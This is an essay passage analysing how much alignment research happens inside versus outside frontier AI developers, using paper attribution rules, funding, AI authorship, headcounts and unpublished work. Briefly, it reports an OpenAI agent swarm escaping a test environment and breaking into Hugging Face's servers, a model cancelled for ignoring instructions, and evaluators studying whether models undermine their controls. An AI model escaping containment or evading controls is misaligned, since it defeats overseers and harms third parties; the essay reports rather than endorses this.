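### One fellowship paper under each rule

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured which sentences in that reasoning most affect the answer. Their main method works like this:

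1. Take a sentence from the model's reasoning and have the model continue from it 100 times.
2. Go back to just before the sentence and have the model continue another 100 times.
3. From the second set, keep only the continuations in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets. The more they differ, the more the sentence mattered.

Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than sentences that did calculations.

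The paper has four authors. Paul Bogdan listed Duke University and Uzay Macar listed Aiphabet, which is not a frontier developer. They did the work as part of MATS, supervised by Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who listed no employer but worked at Google DeepMind. The table shows the frontier developers' credit, first counting only the affiliations printed on the paper and then adding the supervisors' employer.

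| Rule | As printed | With Google DeepMind added |
|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 0 | 1 |
| Fractional counting by author | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fractional counting by organisation | 0 | 0.33 |
| Lead attribution, first author | 0 | 0 |
| Lead attribution, last author | 0 | 1 |
| All credit to the fellowship programme | 0 | 0 |

By its printed affiliations, the paper counts as entirely outside research. That may be correct if Nanda and Conmy supervised it in a personal capacity, which would also explain why they listed no employer.

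According to the statement of contributions, Bogdan and Macar did the research, engineering and writing, Nanda was the main supervisor, and Conmy proposed the resampling method described above. Outside researchers therefore did most of the labour, while a developer's employee supplied one of the central ideas. Giving Google DeepMind half the credit seems to overstate its share of the labour, though it may fairly reflect its share of the ideas.

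The paper is mostly outside research if classified by funder. Its acknowledgements list only MATS as a source of support, although Google DeepMind paid the supervisors' salaries.

The model the researchers studied also came from outside the three frontier developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it from one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the sentences into types, so one frontier developer did supply a tool. They generated roughly 290,000 continuations to resample 20 pieces of reasoning, which averaged 144 sentences each. MATS gives its fellows a computing budget, so it probably paid for the resampling.

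A second MATS paper shows how much unlisted employers can affect the count. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to hide a fact, such as the user's gender, and tested ways of extracting it. Two of the seven authors listed Anthropic, two listed institutions in Warsaw and Oxford, and three listed no affiliation. Those three, Nanda, Conmy and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, also worked at Google DeepMind. Including their employer raises the developers' fractional credit from 29% to 71%. The paper studied Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, so a count by model supplier would split it between a frontier developer and another large company.

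Employers missing from the count can't change the total nearly as much, because fellowship papers, though prominent, are a small part of the field's output. Even if the conference count had missed a developer's employee on each of the 48 papers it credited to MATS, the developers' share would rise only from 10% to 12%.

### Outside research with company money

Developers also support outside research with grants, computing power and free use of their models. Authors usually disclose this support in their acknowledgements, but rarely say how much they received. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), a machine learning paper from a group at Stanford, credits American government agencies, several foundations, a gift from Amazon and computing power from a Google research programme. Because it lists no amounts, a count by funder could record that Google supported the paper, but couldn't assign Google a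 fraction of the credit. The only option is full counting, which treats a small donation of computing power the same as a grant that paid for everything.

Company support is a more serious concern when researchers evaluate the funder's own products. *MatrAIx* (2026), a paper on simulating people with AI agents, received funding, computing power and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic, and tested both companies' models. *MatrAIx* discloses this support and states that the sponsors had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The researchers also kept the record of every trial and released their analysis code. The released code is a better safeguard than the statement, because other researchers can check it.

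Neither safeguard helps if a funder shapes which questions researchers ask. The 2025 study of papers funded by large technology companies found that these papers tend to cite one another, which could be a result of that influence. But companies may instead be choosing to fund people who already work on the same topics, and the citations don't show which explanation is correct.

In August 2026, students at the California Institute of Technology asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits for a mathematics competition, expecting to get about $50,000. Anthropic agreed to the full amount and OpenAI promised to match it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Several thousand people then signed an open letter against the event, partly because they worried that AI companies would take credit for the students' work. OpenAI dropped out, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to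 part ways. A trading firm and a nonprofit led by the mathematician Terence Tao took over the support, and the organisers changed the aim from solving open problems to finding new proofs of old results.

The competition survived because other sponsors could replace what the companies had offered. No other sponsor can replace the developer in alignment research on its unreleased model, so researchers doing that work depend much more on the company's goodwill.

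Companies can also help fund the standards that researchers will apply to them. Anthropic and OpenAI are contributing cash, tools and computing power to a $15 million Simons Foundation programme on AI in mathematics. Torres (2026) points out in *No. 031* of the newsletter The Hallway Track that the programme will fund work on standards for AI tools while giving researchers access to those tools.

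The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) addresses this kind of dependence. More than 4,400 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It calls for public research laboratories that are financially independent of industry, and for legal help for academics negotiating with companies. It also says people who work with a company must be free to speak openly about its policies.

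None of these cases shows a company changing a result. They suggest that independence depends more on who chooses the projects and whether the researchers could manage without the money than on where the money comes from. By that test, research funded by the grants UK AISI awarded partly with OpenAI's money is closer to independent than research funded by a grant OpenAI awards directly.

### Who signs when an AI model did the work

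The debate over who gets credit for research by AI models is most advanced in mathematics, because models have already solved major problems there. The answers mathematicians have proposed would affect a count of alignment research differently.

OpenAI listed itself as the only author on its paper disproving the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the blog that the result was an achievement of the whole company, and that the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof shouldn't be singled out. When OpenAI later published ten more results, it said that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI "would misrepresent" the system's contribution, but it took responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

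*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that Anthropic lists Claude as the author, but the company doesn't always do so. Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in his own name, saying that he had discovered it "working with Claude." *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes him as a mathematician at both Anthropic and Harvard, so even this one human author is hard to assign to a sector.

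The *Leiden Declaration* reserves credit and responsibility for humans and asks authors to disclose the tools they used. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computer science publisher, goes further by requiring every author to be an identifiable human and not allowing collective authorship, so neither "Claude" nor "OpenAI" can be listed as an author. Michael Harris, who helped write the Declaration, points out these rules in *Quick clarification on authorship* on his blog, Silicon Reckoner.

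The argument for listing only humans as authors is that a model can't take responsibility for a mistake. A reader of Harris's blog replied that a model could still be a co-author, because ACM's rules already make every human author responsible for the whole paper. Under OpenAI's approach, the company takes responsibility for a proof but credits its system with the argument.

A stricter norm for authorship would leave some results without an author. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an advisory group of mathematicians, describes a long-standing rule that authors should understand a paper's argument and have verified it themselves. Alpöge used software to verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is more than 250,000 pages long and would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

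This example shows how each rule affects a count by sector. In this example, three people produce an alignment paper, and a frontier developer's model does most of the work. The table shows the developer's credit under fractional counting.

| Who signs | Three developer employees | Three university researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The people only | 1 | 0 |
| The company only | 1 | Doesn't apply |
| The people and the model, counted as its developer's employee | 1 | 0.25 |
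| The model only, counted as its developer's employee | 1 | 1 |
| The model only, counted as having no employer | No credit to anyone | No credit to anyone |

Whether a count treats the model as an author hardly matters for research done entirely inside a developer, unless the count discards authors without an employer. It matters a great deal for outside researchers who use a developer's model. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a case in between, a physics paper from February 2026 by four physicists and Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager who signed "on behalf of" ChatGPT. Because the model was treated as an author, Weil's name gives OpenAI a fifth of the paper under fractional counting and a whole paper under full counting.

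Fractional counting can also be misleading when a paper lists a company as an author. If a paper is by "OpenAI" and two university researchers, OpenAI gets a third of the credit however many of its employees worked on it.

Some safety researchers already follow the Declaration's approach. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a MATS-supported paper on detecting hidden AI computation, lists the Claude and GPT models that helped with its code and checked its algebra. Its human authors take full responsibility for the work. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), an interpretability paper, acknowledges that an AI agent platform from the start-up Goodfire ran several exploratory experiments autonomously. Neither paper lists an AI system as an author, and the use of AI doesn't change the sector in which either paper is counted.

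Naming models as authors could quickly change the split between research done inside and outside frontier developers. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. That month, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's article on authorship.

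Suppose the same people had done the same research, but the safety papers without a developer author had listed a frontier developer's model as an author at those rates. Under full counting, the developers' share of the conference papers would rise from 10% to 15% if only substantial contributions counted. If any use counted, it would rise to 33% at the August rate and 55% at the November rate.

Developers could also raise their share by releasing many AI-generated papers at once. OpenAI published more than 700 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, according to *「OpenAIとの協力を停止せよ」人間中心とAI共存で数学界対立*, a Japanese news report from ビジネス+IT. Adding 700 such papers on alignment to the conference collection would raise the developers' share from 10% to 31%. Changing who signs the papers would not affect this share, because the people who prompted the model and checked its work would also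 be the developer's employees.

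## Where the researchers work

Frontier developers produce about a tenth of conference papers on alignment, and headcounts can help check whether this reflects their share of the research. If they also employ about a tenth of alignment researchers, most of the field works outside them by either measure. A much larger share of researchers would mean that paper counts understate how much research they do.

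The available headcounts vary widely. One estimate is 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, while another is reportedly about 373 at those three companies and xAI. Much of the gap probably comes from counting different jobs.

### A list of 69 organisations

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the more detailed headcount. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an "intuitive guess" at its number of FTEs. The estimates for the 66 groups still active add up to 604 technical FTEs, which the table sorts by type of employer.

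| Employer | Groups | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 3 | 85 | 14% |
| Meta | 1 | 5 | 1% |
| University groups | 17 | 136 | 23% |
| Government bodies | 2 | 51 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, start-ups and independent researchers | 43 | 327 | 54% |

Of the 85 people at the developers, 40 are at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Adding Meta raises the inside share from 14% to 15%. UK AISI is the largest single employer on the list, with 50 people. METR has 31 and the start-up Goodfire has 29, each about as many as Google DeepMind.

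Some of the outside staff don't do alignment research. MATS (20 FTEs) trains researchers, Constellation (18) and the London Initiative for AI Safety (10) mainly provide offices and programmes, and Epoch AI (5) studies trends in AI. Leaving out all four raises the developers' share to only 15%.

The figures for individual organizations are rough. One reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs weekend research competitions, was on the list twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. The corrected list has it once, with 30 FTEs, the same number as Google DeepMind.

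### Are the developers' figures too low?

Another reader was surprised by how few people the list showed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a third thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members. McAleese replied that the estimates were based partly on the companies' research agendas and published work, and covered only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. McAleese conceded that the figures might be too low, because these companies were growing quickly and many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

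The readers were probably right. Arb Research's survey of the field at the end of 2025 listed "some names" in safety at each company: 17 at OpenAI, 29 at Google DeepMind and 23 at Anthropic. That partial list already has 69 people, compared with McAleese's total of 85, and its 17 for OpenAI exceed McAleese's 15 FTEs. Not all of the 17 work full time on safety or for OpenAI. Zico Kolter, for example, is a professor who sits on its board. But the survey also listed 13 safety teams at Anthropic, which would average about three people each if the company had only 40 people working on safety.

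Doubling the three developers' figures would raise their share from 14% to 25%. But McAleese's list probably misses many outside researchers too. It is a list of organisations, so it leaves out professors who study alignment in ordinary computer science departments. Most safety papers in the 2026 conference count had no visible link to the field's own organisations or funders, so the list probably omits many of their authors.

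One reader pointed out that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen with each revision. If that pattern continued, the reader suggested, the current total was probably too low by 50% to 100%. The developers' share would still be 14% if the counts inside and outside the developers were too low by the same percentage.

### Growth that the list can't show

McAleese estimates that the number of technical FTEs has grown by 21% a year and the number of organisations by 24%. Readers objected that the estimates for early years were too high, and McAleese agreed that the 2015 estimate was, since the list implied around 50 FTEs for that year.

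The calculation gives each organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since it was founded, which puts 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010, when DeepMind was a new start-up. The total can therefore rise only when a new organisation appears, not when existing ones hire. Since the early figures are too high, the field probably grew faster than 21% a year.

This also means the list can't be used to track the inside share over time. The same method gives the three developers 85 of 264 FTEs (32%) in 2021 and 14% in 2025. Their share falls only because dozens of outside groups joined the list while the method counts Anthropic as 40 people in every year.

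### The Bloomberg count

In the March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson gave a higher figure for the developers, which she called "a rough estimate" (Olson, 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's unsigned summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up about 3.4%.

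OpenAI accounts for most of the difference between Mentat's figures and McAleese's. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, compared with McAleese's 15, and xAI's at two or three. That leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, compared with McAleese's 70. Readers had questioned McAleese's low figures for those two companies.

Combining the two sources gives the developers a much larger share, 42% of the total, with 373 people at the developers and McAleese's 519 everywhere else. McAleese's figure dates from 2025, and a year's growth at 21% would lower the developers' share to 37%.

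That calculation probably compares a broad count of the developers' staff with a narrow count of everyone else. Mentat notes that Olson does not define "safety", and that alignment research, testing models for weaknesses, policing misuse and policy work are different jobs. Olson's reasons for concern include AI's errors and its effects on users' mental health, which suggests a broad view of safety work. McAleese's 519 covers only technical work. A separate list in the same analysis has 489 people in governance, policy and advocacy, 20 of them at OpenAI and DeepMind.

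The next table shows how much the choice of jobs matters.

| What the count includes | Inside | Outside | Inside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical list | 85 | 519 | 14% |
| The same list, with the three developers' figures doubled | 170 | 519 | 25% |
| Olson's total, but with McAleese's figure for OpenAI | 188 | 519 | 27% |
| Olson's total, with governance and advocacy staff added outside | 373 | 988 | 27% |
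| Olson's total and McAleese's technical list | 373 | 519 | 42% |

I estimate that 15% to 30% of alignment researchers work at the developers. The 14% estimate relies on figures for the developers that are almost certainly too low, and the 42% estimate is right only if nearly all of the 373 people in Olson's figure do technical research.

### Safety jobs that aren't alignment research

Anthropic's hiring shows how many people a broad definition can add to the count. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) found 32 openings at the company for roles meant to stop people misusing its models, including analysts who specialise in explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. Filling them all would add almost as many safety staff as McAleese attributes to Anthropic in total. An analyst who looks for users asking about nuclear material does useful safety work, but doesn't study whether the model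 pursues its developer's aims.

A broad definition of alignment could add even more people than a broad definition of safety. After a model's initial training on text, post-training teams adjust its behavior with methods such as learning from human feedback. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs at AI companies work on alignment "in some sense" in this way. If 500 of them worked at the three frontier developers and weren't already on McAleese's list, the inside share would reach 53%. That is too high for alignment research in the usual sense, because some work for other companies and most are also trying to make the product better at ordinary tasks. On these figures, the frontier developers could employ a majority of alignment researchers only if much of post-training counts as alignment research.

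Reorganisations make such jobs harder to separate. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Meta already described safety as "integrated into" its capabilities research, according to Arb Research. After a merger like this, a count of safety team members could fall even if everyone kept doing the same work.

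### What the headcounts imply for the two views

In every count in the table, most researchers work outside the developers, which supports the view that outsiders do most alignment research. Their majority is smaller than it is for papers, though. At the conferences, papers without a developer author outnumber those with one by about nine to one. Outside researchers outnumber the developers' staff by about six to one on McAleese's list, and by only 1.4 to one using Olson's total.

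The view that developers produce the most important research therefore requires a much smaller advantage per person than per paper. For developers to do half of all alignment research by value, their average researcher would have to contribute as much as 6.1 outside researchers on McAleese's figures, or 1.4 on Olson's. If 25% of researchers worked inside developers, the factor would be three. A factor of 1.4 is easy to believe for experiments on large models, since developers have better models and far more computing power. A factor of six is much harder to defend across the whole field, which includes theory and tests that anyone can run on a released model.

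Publication rates suggest that many of the 373 aren't alignment researchers. The 232 conference papers with a developer author come to 0.6 for each of the 373, compared with about four for each of the 519 people outside. With McAleese's figure of 85 people instead of 373, the developers' rate is 2.7. These rates are crude, because the papers cover seven years and many of the outside authors aren't among the 519. But if all 373 were doing publishable research, only very strong secrecy could explain a rate as low as 0.6.

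### Safety staff as a share of each company

Arb Research also gives upper limits for the safety team's share of each company's staff. They appear to be 5% at Anthropic, 3% at Google DeepMind and at OpenAI, 2% at Meta and 1% at xAI.

These limits are hard to reconcile with Olson's count. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff and they were under 3% of its employees, it would have had more than 6,600 employees, or about 60% of the 11,000 at all four companies. Either one of the estimates is wrong or Arb Research defined safety teams more narrowly than Olson did.

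The safety team's share of a company can also fall while the company's share of the field rises. Mentat notes that OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026. Suppose a developer with 4,000 employees, 120 of them in safety, grows to 8,000 and expands the safety team to 180. The team's share of staff falls from 3% to 2.25%, but the team gains 60 people, as many as McAleese lists for Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR combined. A low percentage is evidence about a company's priorities but doesn't show much about where alignment researchers work.

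### Job postings

Job postings are more current than staff lists, but the published analyses don't separate alignment from other research. Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined openings in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

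OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its listed roles, so by those percentages it had roughly 700 openings in total, including about 50 in research. Alignment would be some fraction of those 50. But as Denain and Hutcheson point out, one listing can lead to ten hires or to none, and postings don't show how many people a team already has.

Other evidence on job postings is more limited. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, based on the career-advice nonprofit's job board, found fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI in 2025 than in 2024, and more at Google DeepMind. The nonprofit warns that employers often don't advertise roles for very experienced people, so job boards miss some of the most sought-after researchers.

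Outside groups are hiring too. *Coverage roster*, one person's record of job openings in the field, listed 24 at Goodfire, 15 at the Center for AI Safety, 12 at Apollo Research, 6 at UK AISI and 3 at METR in mid-2026. Goodfire had only 29 technical staff on McAleese's list a year earlier, so it was expanding fast, although some of its openings may not be for researchers.

Better evidence from job postings should be possible. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes a daily archive of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which someone could sort into alignment, other safety work and everything else. Comparing these companies with outside groups would require a similar archive for those groups.

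### Where former fellows work

Fellowship programmes train many of the field's new researchers, so where their alumni work should give some idea of how the split is changing. The largest dataset is from Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes. About 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, and most of those worked for nonprofits rather than for developers, universities, governments or start-ups.

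When a reader asked how many had gone to frontier developers, Clay estimated that about 30, or 4.5%, worked there outside the safety teams. The estimate excluded people on those teams, who matter most for the split between research inside and outside the developers.

The choice of programmes also explains part of the nonprofits' lead. About a third of the places in the data were at four programmes that train people mainly for policy, governance or journalism, where developers are not the obvious employers. The profiles cover at most about half of all alumni, since many people don't mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay did not formally define working in AI safety, relied partly on AI tools to extract the data, and describes the results as directional.

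MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on alignment or control, another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% said they worked on AI capabilities.

The survey has no published breakdown by employer, but developers must have employed less than 63% of the alumni doing alignment research. The share would be 63% if everyone in the 49% group had worked for a developer, but that group included people at nonprofits such as MIRI. The independent researchers all worked outside the developers. People who had left the field may also have been less likely to reply, and these alumni finished before the developers' more recent hiring.

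I wouldn't use a later MATS survey to estimate the split, though it seems to show the opposite. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni replied, and MATS's table for 106 of them implies that about 81% were at a "frontier lab". The same table puts about 95% at an "AI safety org", so the categories must overlap heavily. It also puts at least 80% of alumni at a frontier developer in six of the nine groups, which is hard to believe when so many alumni have joined or founded nonprofits and start-ups. The table can't be a simple record of current employers. MATS also warns that the survey attracted mainly engaged and successful alumni.

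Alumni also create new outside employers. MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, among which it counts Apollo Research and Timaeus. With 446 fellows so far, that would be roughly 45 founders. A founder can shift the balance between inside and outside more than a fellow who joins Anthropic, because a founder can hire a whole team.

Even a perfect alumni survey would miss most of the developers' senior staff, who entered the field before these programmes existed or came directly from machine learning. Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of alignment researchers that records who employs them. Surveying a random sample of people who recently published safety papers would be a reasonable start, but it would leave out developers' staff whose research stays internal.

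## Research that developers do not publish

Public counts of alignment research leave out work that developers do not publish. If developers leave a larger fraction of their work unpublished than outside researchers do, their share of all alignment research is larger than their one-tenth share of conference papers.

There is good evidence that developers hold back some research, but none of it gives a fraction.

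### Four kinds of unpublished work

Developers keep some results internal because competitors could use them. Even safety research can help a rival, because it often makes models more useful as well. Learning from human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique and later made chatbots more helpful. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that the three frontier developers had published between January 2022 and July 2024, but warned that the developers might have done more research than they published.

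Developers also withhold research for security reasons. A paper explaining how a developer catches people who misuse its model would also show those people what they have to evade. Delaney and colleagues expect this to matter much more in some areas than in others. Interpretability research is mostly harmless to publish, while some research on resisting attacks is safer unpublished. If security were the main reason, the unpublished work would mostly concern safeguards, and counts of alignment research in the narrow sense would omit less.

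Developers never write up much of their work on production models. People who train a production model to be more honest, for example, learn something about scalable oversight, but they use it in the next model rather than publish it. It is hard to say how much of this work is research. Applying a known method to a new model is engineering, but a team that finds out why the method stopped working has a result that other researchers would want.

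Unpublished research also includes negative results, from experiments that didn't work. Universities leave these unpublished too, so they change the split only if developers leave out a larger proportion. Developers probably do, because a company has a commercial reason not to announce that a safety method failed on its own product, and its researchers depend less on publishing for their careers. But this isn't certain, because conferences prefer positive results whoever submits them.

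### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

In March 2025 Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years at Google. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that publishing had required forcing a way through "regardless of what the rules say." Carlini's publication record still looked healthy, so a count of papers would not have shown the problem.

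A few weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *New rules at Google DeepMind could slow down the pace of AI* (2025). TipRanks' *Google's DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition* describes several approval steps and a six-month delay for some papers. Researchers also said that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models or weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that Google DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

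These four articles all draw on the same newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence. Carlini's first-hand account supports it. The report was about AI research in general, but much of alignment researchers' work is looking for weaknesses in models, so a reluctance to publish weaknesses would affect them more than most researchers. The fall in Google DeepMind's output from 2023 to 2024 fits the report, although output also fell at several universities.

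Delaying a paper matters less than never publishing it, because the paper eventually appears. But in a fast-growing field, delays still make developers' current share of research look smaller than it is. The number of safety papers at the three largest machine learning conferences doubled from 2024 to 2025. If developers and outside researchers both doubled their output every year, and every developer paper came out six months late, a true developer share of 14% would look like 10%. Google DeepMind reportedly delayed only some papers, so the real effect would be smaller.

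There is less evidence about the other two developers. Carlini understood that Anthropic treats safety as research and publishes it, but doesn't publish how it trains its best models or designs products. Carlini was about to start work there and had received assurances that other employees might not get. At OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the safety researchers who left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of very capable AI. Kokotajlo also said that communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

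### Findings that appear without a paper

Developers release some alignment results in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model, and in risk reports, which explain how dangerous they think their models are and what they are doing about it. These documents can contain findings about a company's newest models that do not appear in any paper. They are hard to count because one system card may draw on months of work by dozens of people.

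Developers often leave out details that other researchers would need to repeat their tests. Röttger and colleagues found that most leading model releases that reported safety results used undisclosed data. Outside assessments can also have gaps. In METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Some findings become public only as the reason for a business decision. In 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). Whether a model follows instructions is a central question in alignment. OpenAI must have measured how often the model failed to do so, and may have looked into the cause, but other researchers can't learn how to avoid the same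 fault from news of a cancelled product.

### Counting the developers' own publication pages

One way to look for missing work is to search developers' websites instead of conferences. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) analyzed 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023.

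A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke turned the safety probability into a yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how its share of safety work changed over time.

The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke found Anthropic's decline the most surprising result and suggested that the company's product teams might simply have become more vocal. The three companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so their ranking is uncertain. The units also differ, since a post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in an index of papers. Finke called the measurement accurate but doubted its connection to the quantity of interest.

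Readers on an online forum pointed out that the program used in Finke's analysis hadn't searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place the company publishes many of its safety posts. If Anthropic had gradually moved its technical safety posts there, the main page would show a decline even though the company was publishing as much safety research as before. Finke agreed to add the blog in a second version.

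Another reader argued that public documents could not answer the question. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers the share of its papers that are about safety. More importantly, none of the three developers publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. Finke had expected developers to publish successful results after about six months, but the reader replied that frontier developers rarely share research that improves their best models, though many still publish safety work.

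This objection is right, and the figures could be far off. Suppose a developer finishes 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects, and publishes half of the safety work and a tenth of the rest. Its website then lists ten safety posts and eight others, so safety makes up 56% of the posts but 20% of the research. If the company instead publishes only four of the capabilities projects, the safety share of its posts rises to 71%. OpenAI's rising share could therefore reflect more secrecy about capabilities, more safety research, or both.

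The analysis also measures safety's share of each company's publications rather than each company's share of the field's safety research. Its most relevant evidence on the split between research inside and outside developers is a passing remark that Finke knew safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seemed to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This evidence is second-hand, but unlike the *Financial Times* report, it is specifically about safety research.

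### What employees may tell outsiders

Outsiders can also learn about a developer's internal research by talking to its employees. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which raised the question of how much employees may say.

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

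OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." A week later it repeated that they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

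The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that they kept to the company's norms as these stood at the time:

- Korbak was told in a meeting that the problem was the way of communicating with METR. The letter says that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation while it was going on.
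- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. After opening a sensitive message by accident, Wang reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

They also deny leaking information to the press about OpenAI's newest models.

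The accounts conflict on whether the rules were clear, and outsiders can't tell which is right without the policies or the details of the alleged violations. The Straits Times reported that the violations OpenAI alleged on 1 October included work with an external organisation that evaluates models. That report is more consistent with Korbak's account than with OpenAI's later statements. Yet three weeks before the news broke, Korbak had publicly criticised OpenAI while praising the freedom to do so, which suggests that open criticism was normal there at the time.

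Korbak and colleagues say that their dismissal has made people they used to work with afraid to speak, which could make it harder for outsiders to hear about unpublished research. They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. No survey of OpenAI's staff tests whether they are afraid to speak, but unclear rules would make most people cautious. Neither side describes OpenAI blocking a paper, so the episode gives no direct evidence about what fraction of research stays unpublished.

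In November OpenAI announced a more formal arrangement, in which staff from Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's pilot places six people there for four months to study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

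Those terms are better than silence but fall well short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo can have substantive conversations without OpenAI's involvement only with employees on an approved list, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, said the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

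### How much hidden work would change the split

Suppose developers write a share *p* of published papers and hold back a fraction *h* of their comparable work, meaning projects substantial enough to have become papers. Outsiders hold back a fraction *u* of theirs. The developers' true share is then

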